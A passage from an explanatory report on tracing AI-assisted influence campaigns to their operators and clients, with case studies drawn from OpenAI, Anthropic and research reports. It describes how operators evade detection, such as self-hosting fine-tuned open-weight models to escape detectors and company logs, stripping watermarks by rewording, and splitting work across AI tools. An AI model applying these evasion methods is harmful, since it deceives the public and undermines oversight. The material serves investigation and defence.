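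Proving that one of these patterns was a real campaign would require other evidence, such as login records, an AI company's logs or an admission. It would also help if the method detected a network that someone had already exposed by other means. *digital yard signs*, a Clemson University report, describes a suitable network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that posted more than 130,000 times around the same election.

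Investigators have often found such networks without using a detector. Most researchers find the bots by chance or through a tip, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). Elise Thomas, a researcher interviewed in DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024), confirmed her suspicions about pro-Trump accounts by looking for "refusals and confessions", posts in which the model declined a request or identified itself as an AI. A person can type a fake refusal as a joke, but several refusals on accounts that otherwise pose as ordinary voters are much stronger evidence than a detector's score.

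### Matching posts to an AI company's records

An AI company that keeps its users' conversations can compare what its model wrote with what later appeared in public. OpenAI used this method to connect the accounts that posted the Rybar user's tweets, in a case it named "Fish Food". The method works on posts too short for a detector, especially if several come from one request.

The strength of a match as evidence depends on the text and the timing. Thousands of people might independently post "Well said!", but a long, unusual sentence is very unlikely to match by chance. The model must also have produced the text before the post appeared. If the post came first, the user may have pasted it into the chatbot to have it translated or explained.

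Even a perfect match does not show who controls the account that posted the text, as OpenAI found in the Rybar case. Outsiders also have to trust the company, because its logs are private and it usually publishes only selected examples. If someone rewrites the text before posting it, an exact search will miss it.

The biggest gap is that each company can search only its own records. A post that Claude wrote won't be in OpenAI's logs, so finding no match there doesn't mean a person wrote it. When operators run open-weight models themselves, the companies have no logs to search. OpenAI learned of the Chinese police-linked teams' experiments with such models only because one user asked ChatGPT to edit reports that mentioned them.

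Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could in principle recognise posts that GPTZero could not. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on rented computers, where Meta could not have seen what the models wrote. An operator who did the same would escape both the detector and the developer's logs. The campaigns in AI companies' threat reports are therefore a poor guide to how many campaigns use AI, or which models they use most.

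### Watermarks and provenance data

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each token, then nudges the model towards green. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green, so an investigator can calculate the false-positive rate as if each token were a coin toss.

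Suppose 65% of a text's tokens are green. In a 200-token article, that is 130 green tokens, and unmarked text would have that many or more only about once in 75,000 times. In a 20-token reply, it is 13 green tokens, and unmarked text would have at least that many about 13% of the time. A watermark avoids a detector's bias against certain styles of writing, but it needs a fairly long text.

Rewording or translating a text can also remove the watermark by replacing the marked words. The text will only have a watermark if the operator uses a model that adds one, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out. A clear watermark is therefore strong evidence that AI wrote the text, but the lack of one is very little evidence that a person did. A watermark may be most useful to an investigator for showing which company's model produced the text, and so which company to ask for records.

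Provenance data is a digitally signed record attached to a file, showing which tool made the file and how people have edited it. It can help identify an AI-generated picture or video if the record survives. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and some platforms remove it when users upload a file. Text pasted into a post normally has no file to carry such a record.

Visible labels depend on the cooperation of whoever posts the content. The EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, but an operator who is already hiding who runs the accounts has little reason to comply.

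### Why AI authorship names neither the operator nor the client

Even if a log match proves that a post was AI-generated, that does little to narrow the list of possible operators, because a ministry, a contractor, a spammer and a lone enthusiast can all use the same model. Campaigns that put their own names on their websites also use AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that they are doing so more often, and without disclosing it.

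Dawkins and colleagues call the detection of AI content "only one piece of evidence in a broader assessment". An AI company's records may help to identify an operator because they include the customer's account details and requests, which a detector's score does not. The client is even harder to identify, because a freelancer who asks a chatbot for 50 comments about a mayor does not need to say who is paying, and may not know.

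Nor does human writing clear a campaign, since Rally Forge's teenagers had no chatbot to write for them.

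## Tracing accounts to the people who operate them

Nobody holds all the evidence about who controls an account. A platform can see when and from where someone logs in, which device they use and how they pay for advertising. An AI company can read its customers' prompts and uploaded documents, but often does not know where the results end up. Outside researchers look up domain registrations, hosting companies, a page's former names and other places where a photograph appears. Journalists find insiders and leaked documents, and courts can order people to hand over records.

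Investigators therefore share leads. OpenAI began investigating the articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin" after a tip from Meta. Information from OpenAI later helped Meta act against accounts connected with the International Burke Institute, the supposed expert institute in Israel.

### How the clues can mislead

A VPN routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country, so a platform that relies on the connection's address will record the wrong location. But using a VPN isn't evidence of a covert operation. OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from Russia, so even a student in Omsk who wants help with an essay needs a VPN.

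Platforms publish a little of their location data. Facebook lists the countries from which people manage some pages, including El Horizonte, one of the Trolling Stone pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. According to OpenAI, the page listed an editorial address in Argentina, but its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. These locations are good evidence against the address, but they do not show which of the managers was in charge, or that those in Pakistan were hired help.

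Operators can also buy accounts. The platform's records of who opened a purchased account lead to the seller, and only the later logins lead to the operator.

People who disguise their location may still write prompts in the language they find easiest. OpenAI found users who presented themselves as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy when writing to US officials and policy analysts. They prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, the standard on the mainland, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional characters. OpenAI inferred that they were on the mainland, which is plausible, although many people from the mainland live in Hong Kong. The users were also mostly active during mainland business hours. This makes an operator in America less likely, but it doesn't distinguish the mainland from Hong Kong, which share a time zone.

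Some operators divide their work among several companies' AI tools, so no one company sees all of it. The user behind the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to make videos with other companies' models. Many requests also look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translating a text or creating a website in a "gray zone", because both are ordinary tasks that can also be part of a campaign.

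Outside researchers can search for other copies of a photograph, but a match identifies the person in the picture, who may be a victim rather than the account's operator. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used the faces of real influencers, some of them Canadian, to read scripts about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The operators used AI to generate the voices and redraw the lips. Steel concluded that the network was "almost certainly" run from outside North America, so the Canadian faces would have misled anyone trying to locate the operators.

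Domain records may not identify who runs a website, because a registrant can give a false name or use a privacy service that withholds the real one. Websites that share a server may also be unrelated, since a single server can host thousands of them.

Insiders may know only what their employer told them, and leaked documents may be forgeries. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one group of Russian operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents, some of which circulated online.

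An operator can also imitate someone else. The users who promoted the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, and they could just as easily have asked it to make mistakes typical of a Polish speaker. A clue that points to a foreign country is therefore weaker evidence if the operator could easily have planted it.

Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* finds no notable decline in Russian bot activity after strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Viral posts had claimed that the bots fell silent and that this affected the apparent support for Germany's AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK. Even a decline would have shown only that the accounts depended on those data centres, which also serve ordinary customers.

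### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's investigation began with AI-generated posts that promoted the institute. The users who requested them wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and connected through VPNs, and OpenAI concluded that they were very likely in Russia. The language alone would not rule out an Israeli operator, since Israel has a large Russian-speaking population. But someone in Israel can use ChatGPT without a VPN and has less reason to hide that they speak Russian.

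The institute's website gave a street address in Israel. Whoever ran the site copied 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked and credited some of them to the wrong people. An article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI thinks such errors suggest that the operators wanted to hide where the articles came from. In this case a mix-up seems at least as likely, because one of the real authors is called Kate Hooper and the site presented Howell as an expert at Hooper's institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the site later changed the credit to Hooper.

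Quiroz-Gutierrez also contacted people on the institute's list of experts. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, said she had no association with it. Another author learned that the site was using her name only when the reporter contacted her, and two of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, counted at least three current or former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. This is strong evidence of misrepresentation, but it doesn't identify who ran the institute, because a fraudster in Haifa could have made the same false claims.

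Page histories were less decisive. The website was registered in February 2025. Using the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing published there before October, but OpenAI's sample includes articles dated September. The archive may have missed the first articles because it saves pages only occasionally, or someone may have backdated them.

One article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of the Social Democrats, liberals and Greens the "traffic-light coalition", after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI reasonably concluded that someone had drafted the text in a Slavic language and machine-translated it. The word does not show that the draft was in Russian, let alone that the author was in Russia.

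The best evidence linking the institute to the users in Russia is that accounts with the institute's name and logo posted what those users had generated. The Substack account, for example, posted AI-written replies to other writers and asked them to follow the institute. The institute rejected the accusations, arguing in a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez that third parties' use of its name or publications does not in itself prove cooperation or funding. That would be a good defence if strangers had merely shared its articles, but it doesn't explain how text generated by users in Russia reached accounts in the institute's name, unless somebody else ran them.

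One user also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at audiences in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. Someone who preferred to read Russian, perhaps the user or a superior, was evidently keeping track of the channels.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that people very likely in Russia ran the institute's promotion. There is weaker evidence about who ran the institute itself, which Brandt notes lists no founder or leader. Its apparent representatives in Israel may have known about the Russian operators, or may have believed they were working for a genuine institute.

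### "No Bell"

OpenAI named the operation behind the Godsin articles "No Bell" because one article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the point was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI concluded that the account probably originated in Russia.

The user wrote most prompts in English, but the instructions attributed to a manager were in Russian. People sometimes invent a manager to get a chatbot to comply, but this feedback was detailed and concerned particular articles, so a real manager is more likely. The user was therefore probably not a lone enthusiast, but having a manager doesn't show whether they worked for a ministry, a contractor or a newspaper.

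Facebook's records for the pages that posted the user's material placed some managers in Russia and others in Ukraine, although the articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine. The Ukrainian location is poor evidence that Ukrainians were behind the campaign, because it might come from a hired worker, a VPN server, someone in Russian-occupied territory or a previous owner of the page.

Kenya Watchtower used to be named Farmtown5, which casts doubt on its claim to be a Kenyan news outlet. But the old name can also mislead investigators, because the page's creator is probably someone who sells old pages and has never heard of Dr Godsin.

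Godsin claimed a doctorate from Bergen and a post at an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research archive. Catalogues have gaps, so a missing thesis proves little by itself, but an earlier online report had also concluded that he did not exist. His photograph was the same as the St Petersburg law student's, which had apparently been on a Russian networking site for lawyers since the 2010s. Anyone could have copied it, so the match shows that the persona was fake but does not implicate the student.

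OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles. Several people can write under an invented name, so the byline alone does not show that this ChatGPT user produced all of them. OpenAI distinguished the articles it had seen the user generate from those that only carried the byline. It did not name an organisation. The evidence indicates that the operator was probably in Russia and worked for a Russian-speaking manager.

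### "Tech and Tariffs"

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who produced comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy. Accounts that appeared to be fake then posted them on X. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs. They wanted cartoons of Trump with no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably in China.

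Their other requests offered clues about their employer. They asked for assessments of the risk posed by public opinion about protests, school bullying, crowds in Shanghai, incidents involving the police and traffic enforcement. They also asked for a design for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. OpenAI considered the terminology consistent with people associated with China's public security system but could not identify their institution.

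That caution was justified, because all these requests could have come from either a police officer or a contractor who monitors public opinion for the police. OpenAI got further with a similar group of users, who produced posts against American data centres. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced those posts to an unnamed Chinese technology company that had several contracts with regional governments.

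OpenAI also tried to connect the tariff campaign to a set of X accounts that complained, from late 2025, that somebody had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not use its logs to make the link. But some of them reposted a message that a user in the tariff campaign had generated. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same post by an unrelated person within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted that post appeared to be fake, with a recent creation date and few or no followers.

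OpenAI judged that the two groups were probably parts of one network. This is reasonable, but two operators who bought reposts from the same supplier could leave the same pattern. OpenAI was also the target of the complaints, so confirmation from X or an outside researcher would be valuable.

Another overlap was much weaker evidence. One account in the tariff campaign had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection, since anyone can copy a picture.

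### Reports to a superior

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". The Russian users, who targeted Latin America, seldom used ChatGPT to write for the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that they mainly had it write reports to an unknown superior. A search for posts matching ChatGPT's output would have missed most of their work. According to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the reports revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

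In one report, the operators said they had posed as the regional education authority in May 2026 and emailed schools in Lima, Peru, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Russian propaganda uses Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that some schools complied and sent back photographs, if the operators' reports are accurate. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

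The press stories alone do not prove who was behind the emails. Someone can read about an event in a newspaper and falsely claim credit for it, as OpenAI found these operators had done. An internal report is better evidence when it contains details that were not public, such as the wording of an email that a school can find in its inbox. Investigators can also check a description of working methods against the accounts' behaviour. WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the behaviour of the Sneer Review network "closely mirrored the procedures" in its operators' performance review.

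The Dark Clark reports also described the Social Research Center, which supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Under her name, they hired, paid and directed researchers in Latin America. Lautman says the centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Unlike the Burke Institute, the centre would have passed a check for copied articles. A journalist who called its staff would have reached real researchers, who would have sincerely denied working for Russia because they apparently did not know they were.

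OpenAI did not say which organisation ran Dark Clark. The most specific lead pointed to Politology, the former Wagner unit that Anthropic linked to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Lautman recounts that the Dark Clark operators claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner.

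These clues are weaker than they look, because people who exaggerate their successes to a superior might well claim someone else's, and a rival or successor would also be curious about Politology. In July 2026, All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude accounts, but it did not establish whether any of them belonged to Dark Clark.

Attributing Dark Clark to Russia's foreign intelligence service goes further than attributing it to Politology, because it also requires that the service controls Politology. A reader who thinks there is a 60% chance that Politology ran Dark Clark and, if so, an 80% chance that the service controls Politology should put the chance of both at 48%.

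Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One of them, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X listed his account as connected through a "West Asia android app" and that Instagram placed his account there in Iran. The ChatGPT users mainly wrote in Persian, and Antoniuk notes that they also drafted internal reports. OpenAI had good evidence linking the activity to Iran and thought it looked like the work of a commercial contractor, but could not identify one.

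### Adding clues together

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine clues. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the claim is true ÷ chance of the clue if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that ten contractors were equally likely to have run a campaign, so the odds that Contractor A ran it are 1 to 9. An investigator then finds three clues, each five times as likely to appear if A is the operator. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by five:

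| Evidence | Odds for Contractor A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No clues | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One clue | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Two independent clues | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| Three independent clues | 125 to 9 | 93% |

None of these clues is strong evidence alone, but together they make a strong case unless they have the same cause.

Suppose a campaign's pages have managers in Lahore, and its posts appear during Pakistani office hours and share some odd English phrases. All three clues appear whenever one particular subcontractor in Lahore does the posting, and none appear otherwise. Contractor A uses this subcontractor for half of its campaigns, and the other nine contractors each use it for a tenth of theirs.

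Each clue still has a likelihood ratio of 50% ÷ 10% = 5. But the three always appear together, so their combined ratio is also 5, and the probability that A is the operator is 36%. An investigator who multiplied the ratios would report 93%.

Real clues are less reliable than this. A second or third clue may help confirm that the subcontractor was involved, but however many there are, they cannot raise the combined ratio above 5. Evidence that did not come through Lahore would be more useful. If the investigator found A's billing details on the campaign's domain, and this was 20 times as likely if A was the operator as if A was not, the odds that A was the operator would rise to 100 to 9, a probability of 92%.

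In the real cases too, clues that seem independent may share a single source. In Tech and Tariffs, one monitoring contract could account for the questions about protests, bullying and traffic, so they may not be separate signs of a police employer. The locations that X and Instagram gave for Hoskins may both come from one phone.

News coverage can also make one source look like several. The Straits Times, Antoniuk and Lautman all rely on OpenAI for the claim that people in Russia ran Dark Clark, so their three articles count as one source for it. In contrast, Quiroz-Gutierrez called the Burke Institute's supposed experts, and Aaronson's denial doesn't depend on OpenAI's report.

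## Tracing the operator to a paying client

In June 2026, the French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign interference online, identified an Israeli company called BlackCore as the operator of a smear campaign around that March's municipal elections. TRT World quotes Viginum's Marc-Antoine Brillant as saying that its investigations had not identified "the sponsor or sponsors, if indeed they exist". A campaign need not have a sponsor, since a contractor can run one at its own expense to impress future customers, or because its owners care who wins. The French government asked Israel to help it find out who, if anyone, had ordered the campaign.

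Three months later, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found signs of a BlackCore customer in Angola. Their report, *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), examines the company's digital infrastructure, which led them to a training programme for Angolan government employees. The trainees launched an influence operation under supervision. This is good evidence that somebody in or close to the Angolan government was a client, although someone else may have paid for the course. It doesn't help identify the client in the French case, since Angola has no obvious interest in who runs a French town hall.

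### Why the trail usually ends at the contractor

Investigators find a contractor through its online activity, but the client's payment usually happens elsewhere. Login records and AI companies' logs can show who ran the accounts. The client and the contractor hold the contract and both want to keep it private, and a bank may have the only record of the transfer. An AI developer learns the client's name if someone types it into a prompt or uploads a document that contains it. Anthropic points out that hiring a company gives the client plausible deniability, so the client is partly paying the contractor for secrecy.

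Many campaigns also involve several companies. The EU and the US sanctioned two Russian firms, Social Design Agency and Struktura, for their part in Doppelganger. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, then found evidence that a third, Argon Labs, had taken part, and CORRECTIV (2024) thought there were probably more. A company at the bottom of a chain of contractors may know only the company directly above it. In 2026, a reporter asked the data firm Refinition about Sniper Advertising, which resells Refinition's services and had registered in the United States as an agent of Israel. Refinition learned of the registration from the reporter's email, according to feralamerica in *Entirely Unaware*. A supplier that denies knowing about a client may therefore be telling the truth.

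Contractors also reuse their accounts. Even if an investigator proves that a client hired a network to post about one subject, someone else may have paid for its posts about another.

It is easy to mistake whoever benefits from a campaign for the client who paid for it. After Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to restrict exports of AI chips, a series of posts attacked it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the posts were similar in timing, language and even errors. They presented the bill as the work of Democrats and "Never-Trumpers", although it had no Democratic sponsors. Mast responded on X with a message to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about "your paid minions". The shared error is fair evidence that the posts had a common source, but it doesn't show that the source was Nvidia. The separate investigation of Urban Legend's influencers also did not identify a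 client.

The content of the posts does little to identify the client here. Nvidia might want such posts, but so might a large shareholder, a Chinese buyer of chips or a contractor hoping to win Nvidia as a customer. If all four would commission much the same posts, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1, and reading more posts would leave the odds unchanged.

### State-directed, state-funded and state-aligned

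When the suspected client is a government, investigators need to say what they think its involvement was.

| Claim | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| State-directed | Officials set the tasks, approve the content or run the accounts themselves |
| State-funded | Public money reaches the operator |
| State-aligned | The content serves a government's position |

A government can direct a campaign without funding it, for example by giving orders to unpaid supporters. It can also fund a broadcaster and let the editors choose the stories. A state-aligned campaign may have no connection with the state.

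Investigators can most easily establish who directed a campaign when the operator is itself a state body. The Iranian users whom Anthropic caught writing propaganda plans hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Their documents carried their institutions' branding, and public sources confirmed some users' roles. One of the institutions, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, belongs to Iran's culture ministry. The branding and public sources are stronger evidence than the users' statements, because anyone can claim to work for a ministry.

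Contractors for state media are harder to classify. Anthropic describes one with links to Russia who used Claude to write articles for the Spanish-language service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The contractor also supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel, and a Sputnik presenter oversaw the work. This shows that someone at a state-owned company directed the work, which is more than alignment with the state, but it doesn't show that anyone in the government knew about the Telegram channel.

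Sometimes investigators can judge how much control a government had without knowing whose employees did the work. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Citizen Lab's view that the operator was the Israeli government or "a sub-contractor working under its close supervision". Either would make the operation state-directed. A contractor that received a grant and chose its own targets would not fit Citizen Lab's description.

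OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the people behind "Tech and Tariffs" were likely supporting activities aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's interests. OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to, so it did not claim that one had paid or instructed them.

### LKM Company's newsrooms

LKM Company, the French advertising agency that Anthropic found rewriting news with opposite slants, ran about 70 fake news sites. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists and an X account each. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the material.

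The sites were easy to connect once Anthropic had found the operator. LKM had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites behind what Anthropic calls a single deployment. Most of the commenting accounts were also created in June and July that year. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

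The network's focus on Congo is also the best clue to a customer. It published 318 articles about the country, which typically supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and on Rwanda. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts had some connection with Congo. An account that described itself as a Congolese civilian "digital army" also followed several of those X accounts. Anthropic concluded that LKM might have been working for at least one customer who cared how the conflict turned out, but it could not confirm a customer and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

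That caution was justified, because the 318 articles about Congo made up less than 4% of the network's output of at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Somebody may have paid for only those articles, with the rest as filler to make the sites look real, or Congo may have been one job among many. If there was a Congolese customer, it could have been a mining company, a political party or a wealthy supporter of the government.

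Anthropic is less cautious when it says that the network changed its politics to suit whoever was paying at the time. It inferred this from the changes, because it had not confirmed any customer. The changes fit a business with several clients, but they would also fit an agency building up websites to sell later, particularly since LKM designed the articles to help the sites rank well in search engines. A French court could order LKM to produce its invoices, which would probably settle the matter.

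### "Data Center Bandwagon"

OpenAI came slightly closer to identifying a client in the case of the users who campaigned against American data centres. Its *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes how these users asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. For one set, they used a regional newspaper's report on a power grid operator's auction prices. Accounts that appeared to be fake then posted the results on X, alongside links to genuine news stories.

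OpenAI concluded that the users were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It has published three kinds of evidence. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They connected through VPNs, which anyone in China would need to use ChatGPT. They also uploaded work reports or asked ChatGPT to write and edit them. One report discussed how to build believable personas on Facebook, combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed the main ones.

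The reports are good evidence of an organised team, because a lone enthusiast has no reason to write up a strategy for keeping accounts active. But the published evidence doesn't identify a company or a province. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had traced the posts to a particular company with several regional government contracts, so OpenAI must have relied on unpublished evidence as well. OpenAI has not published the company's name or the contracts, so outsiders can't check this part of the attribution.

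Even a published contract might not show who ordered the posts about data centres. A company that monitors public opinion for a province could have produced them for another customer, or to show what it could do. A Chinese province has no obvious reason to care about an American grid operator's auction prices.

The users' other work looks more like something Chinese officials would order. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers in the United States to urge a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about American failures. OpenAI calls the activity consistent with a commercial industry that supports the Chinese state's priorities. That supports a claim that the activity aligns with those priorities, and the unnamed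 company's contracts make state funding plausible. But the published evidence does not show that a provincial government ordered the campaign against data centres. OpenAI also has its own interest in data centres.

### The accounts that defended Nvidia

The network that Model Republic exposed in November 2026 had more than 400 apparent sockpuppets, whose personas included day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. From November 2025, they published thousands of posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, generally taking Nvidia's side on chip exports to China. Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former US official who advocates export controls. When the Financial Times published a damaging report about Nvidia's Jensen Huang, six accounts defended him in nearly the same words.

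Tyler Johnston traced the accounts to Koios, an Israeli influence company that claims to have gone out of business. BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee* summarises an earlier investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that linked Koios to fake X profiles and purpose-built websites promoting Serbia's president. Their posts matched a strategy drawn up by associates of Benjamin Netanyahu.

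An Israeli company called Koios had already been linked to this kind of work in the Serbian case, but that doesn't prove that Koios ran the accounts that defended Nvidia. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American, but warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of those, which suggests a VPN or a similar service. The warnings cast doubt on whether the accounts were American, but they don't link them to Israel.

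The accounts' history is more useful. According to Model Republic, they appear to have spent years promoting messages for various clients. If an account was used in a known Koios campaign and later began posting about chips, that would link its past to the company. It would be weaker evidence of who runs the account now, because accounts can change hands. If the operation has closed, as claimed, its former staff or a buyer could have kept the accounts going, but that claim could be false.

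Nvidia told the Midas Project, the group that publishes Model Republic, that it had recently become aware of the accounts and was trying to identify their source, so far without success. If that is true, Nvidia did not knowingly hire the operator. A consultant working for Nvidia could still have passed the job on without telling the company, or someone else with an interest in chip sales could have paid.

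A further reason for caution is that the same accounts back the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. It is more likely that the operator has several clients than that Nvidia supports the Rapid Support Forces, and neither set of posts shows who the clients are.

### The Pentagon's contractors

Researchers had good evidence of the client behind the US military's campaigns but could not identify the contractors. In 2022, Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika studied well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for manipulation and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The accounts had spread pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia. Some of the fake personas shared links to websites whose footers named US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, as the sponsor. DiResta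 (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, recalls that she and her co-authors could not determine which contractors ran which accounts.

The footer was strong evidence about the websites, because their owner had put it there, but weaker evidence about the personas. The contractor that ran a website might also have run the accounts that promoted it, though a different contractor could have done so, and anyone can share a link.

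In 2026, DiResta examined seven newer websites that publish in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish. Two of them, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, say that the US government funds them but don't mention the military. DiResta found that four of the seven shared a Google Tag Manager container with an older site that had named Central Command as its sponsor. A container is a piece of code for managing a site's tracking and advertising tools.

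She then found in Google's public advertising records that General Dynamics Information Technology was buying advertisements for all seven sites and for an openly acknowledged Central Command publication. The company had run the military's first such websites from about 2008. Google had verified it as an advertiser, so the advertising records are better evidence than a name in a domain registration.

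DiResta cautions that the advertisements do not by themselves prove who assigned the work, controlled the articles or gave the orders. A company can buy advertising for a site that somebody else writes. The advertisements also do not establish who ran the fake accounts in 2022, because the newer sites appear to attract readers through advertising rather than fake personas.

Readers who tried to guess the sponsor mostly got it wrong. One user asked Grok, X's chatbot, three times whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist". Users who added a note to a post from one of the Latin American accounts blamed bot farms run by government supporters. DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the US government as the source of the money.

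### STOIC and the Israeli ministry

In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta named the Tel Aviv firm STOIC as the operator of a network that promoted pro-Israel views. The network included United Citizens of Canada, a supposed campaign group that spread false claims about Canadian Muslims. CyberScoop reports that the group's Instagram account had changed its username at least five times since 2019. Clues in source code and on GitHub, a code-sharing website, also pointed to STOIC, according to Michigan Public (2024).

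None of this identified a client. Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers political influence operations around the world* reports that STOIC would not comment on the findings or give details of its clients. It also notes that the firm's vice president for sales had worked as a parliamentary assistant and a lobbyist. Such connections may help a firm win government work, but they don't show that it had any.

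In early June, The New York Times' *Israel Secretly Targets U.S. Lawmakers With Influence Campaign on Gaza War* named Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs as the client, citing four Israeli officials. According to Arab News, the Times also cited documents showing that the ministry had allocated about $2 million and hired STOIC. The campaign began in October 2023, used hundreds of fake accounts and aimed many of its comments at American lawmakers, including House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries.

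Amichai Chikli, the minister responsible, denied involvement, but his denial is weak evidence because a minister would probably deny a covert campaign whether or not he had ordered it. The evidence against the ministry came from separate sources: the platforms had already named STOIC after their own investigations, and the Times then obtained the client's name from officials and documents. Resentful officials or forged documents could have misled the Times, but it would be odd for both to implicate the firm that two American technology companies had just named.

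The ministry very probably commissioned and funded the campaign. A budget and a contract do not show how closely it supervised the work, so the ministry may have approved individual posts or left the details to STOIC.

The ministry's role in this campaign doesn't make it responsible for every similar one. In November 2024, DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* described more than fifty other suspicious accounts. Their message and supposed nationalities resembled those of the accounts in STOIC's network, but that alone would not show that STOIC ran them or that the ministry paid for them.

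### Where a client's name comes from

The Times needed documents that recorded the contract and people who knew about it. In other cases, the client's name was in a public register. US law generally requires anyone doing political or publicity work in the country for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, which publishes the filings.

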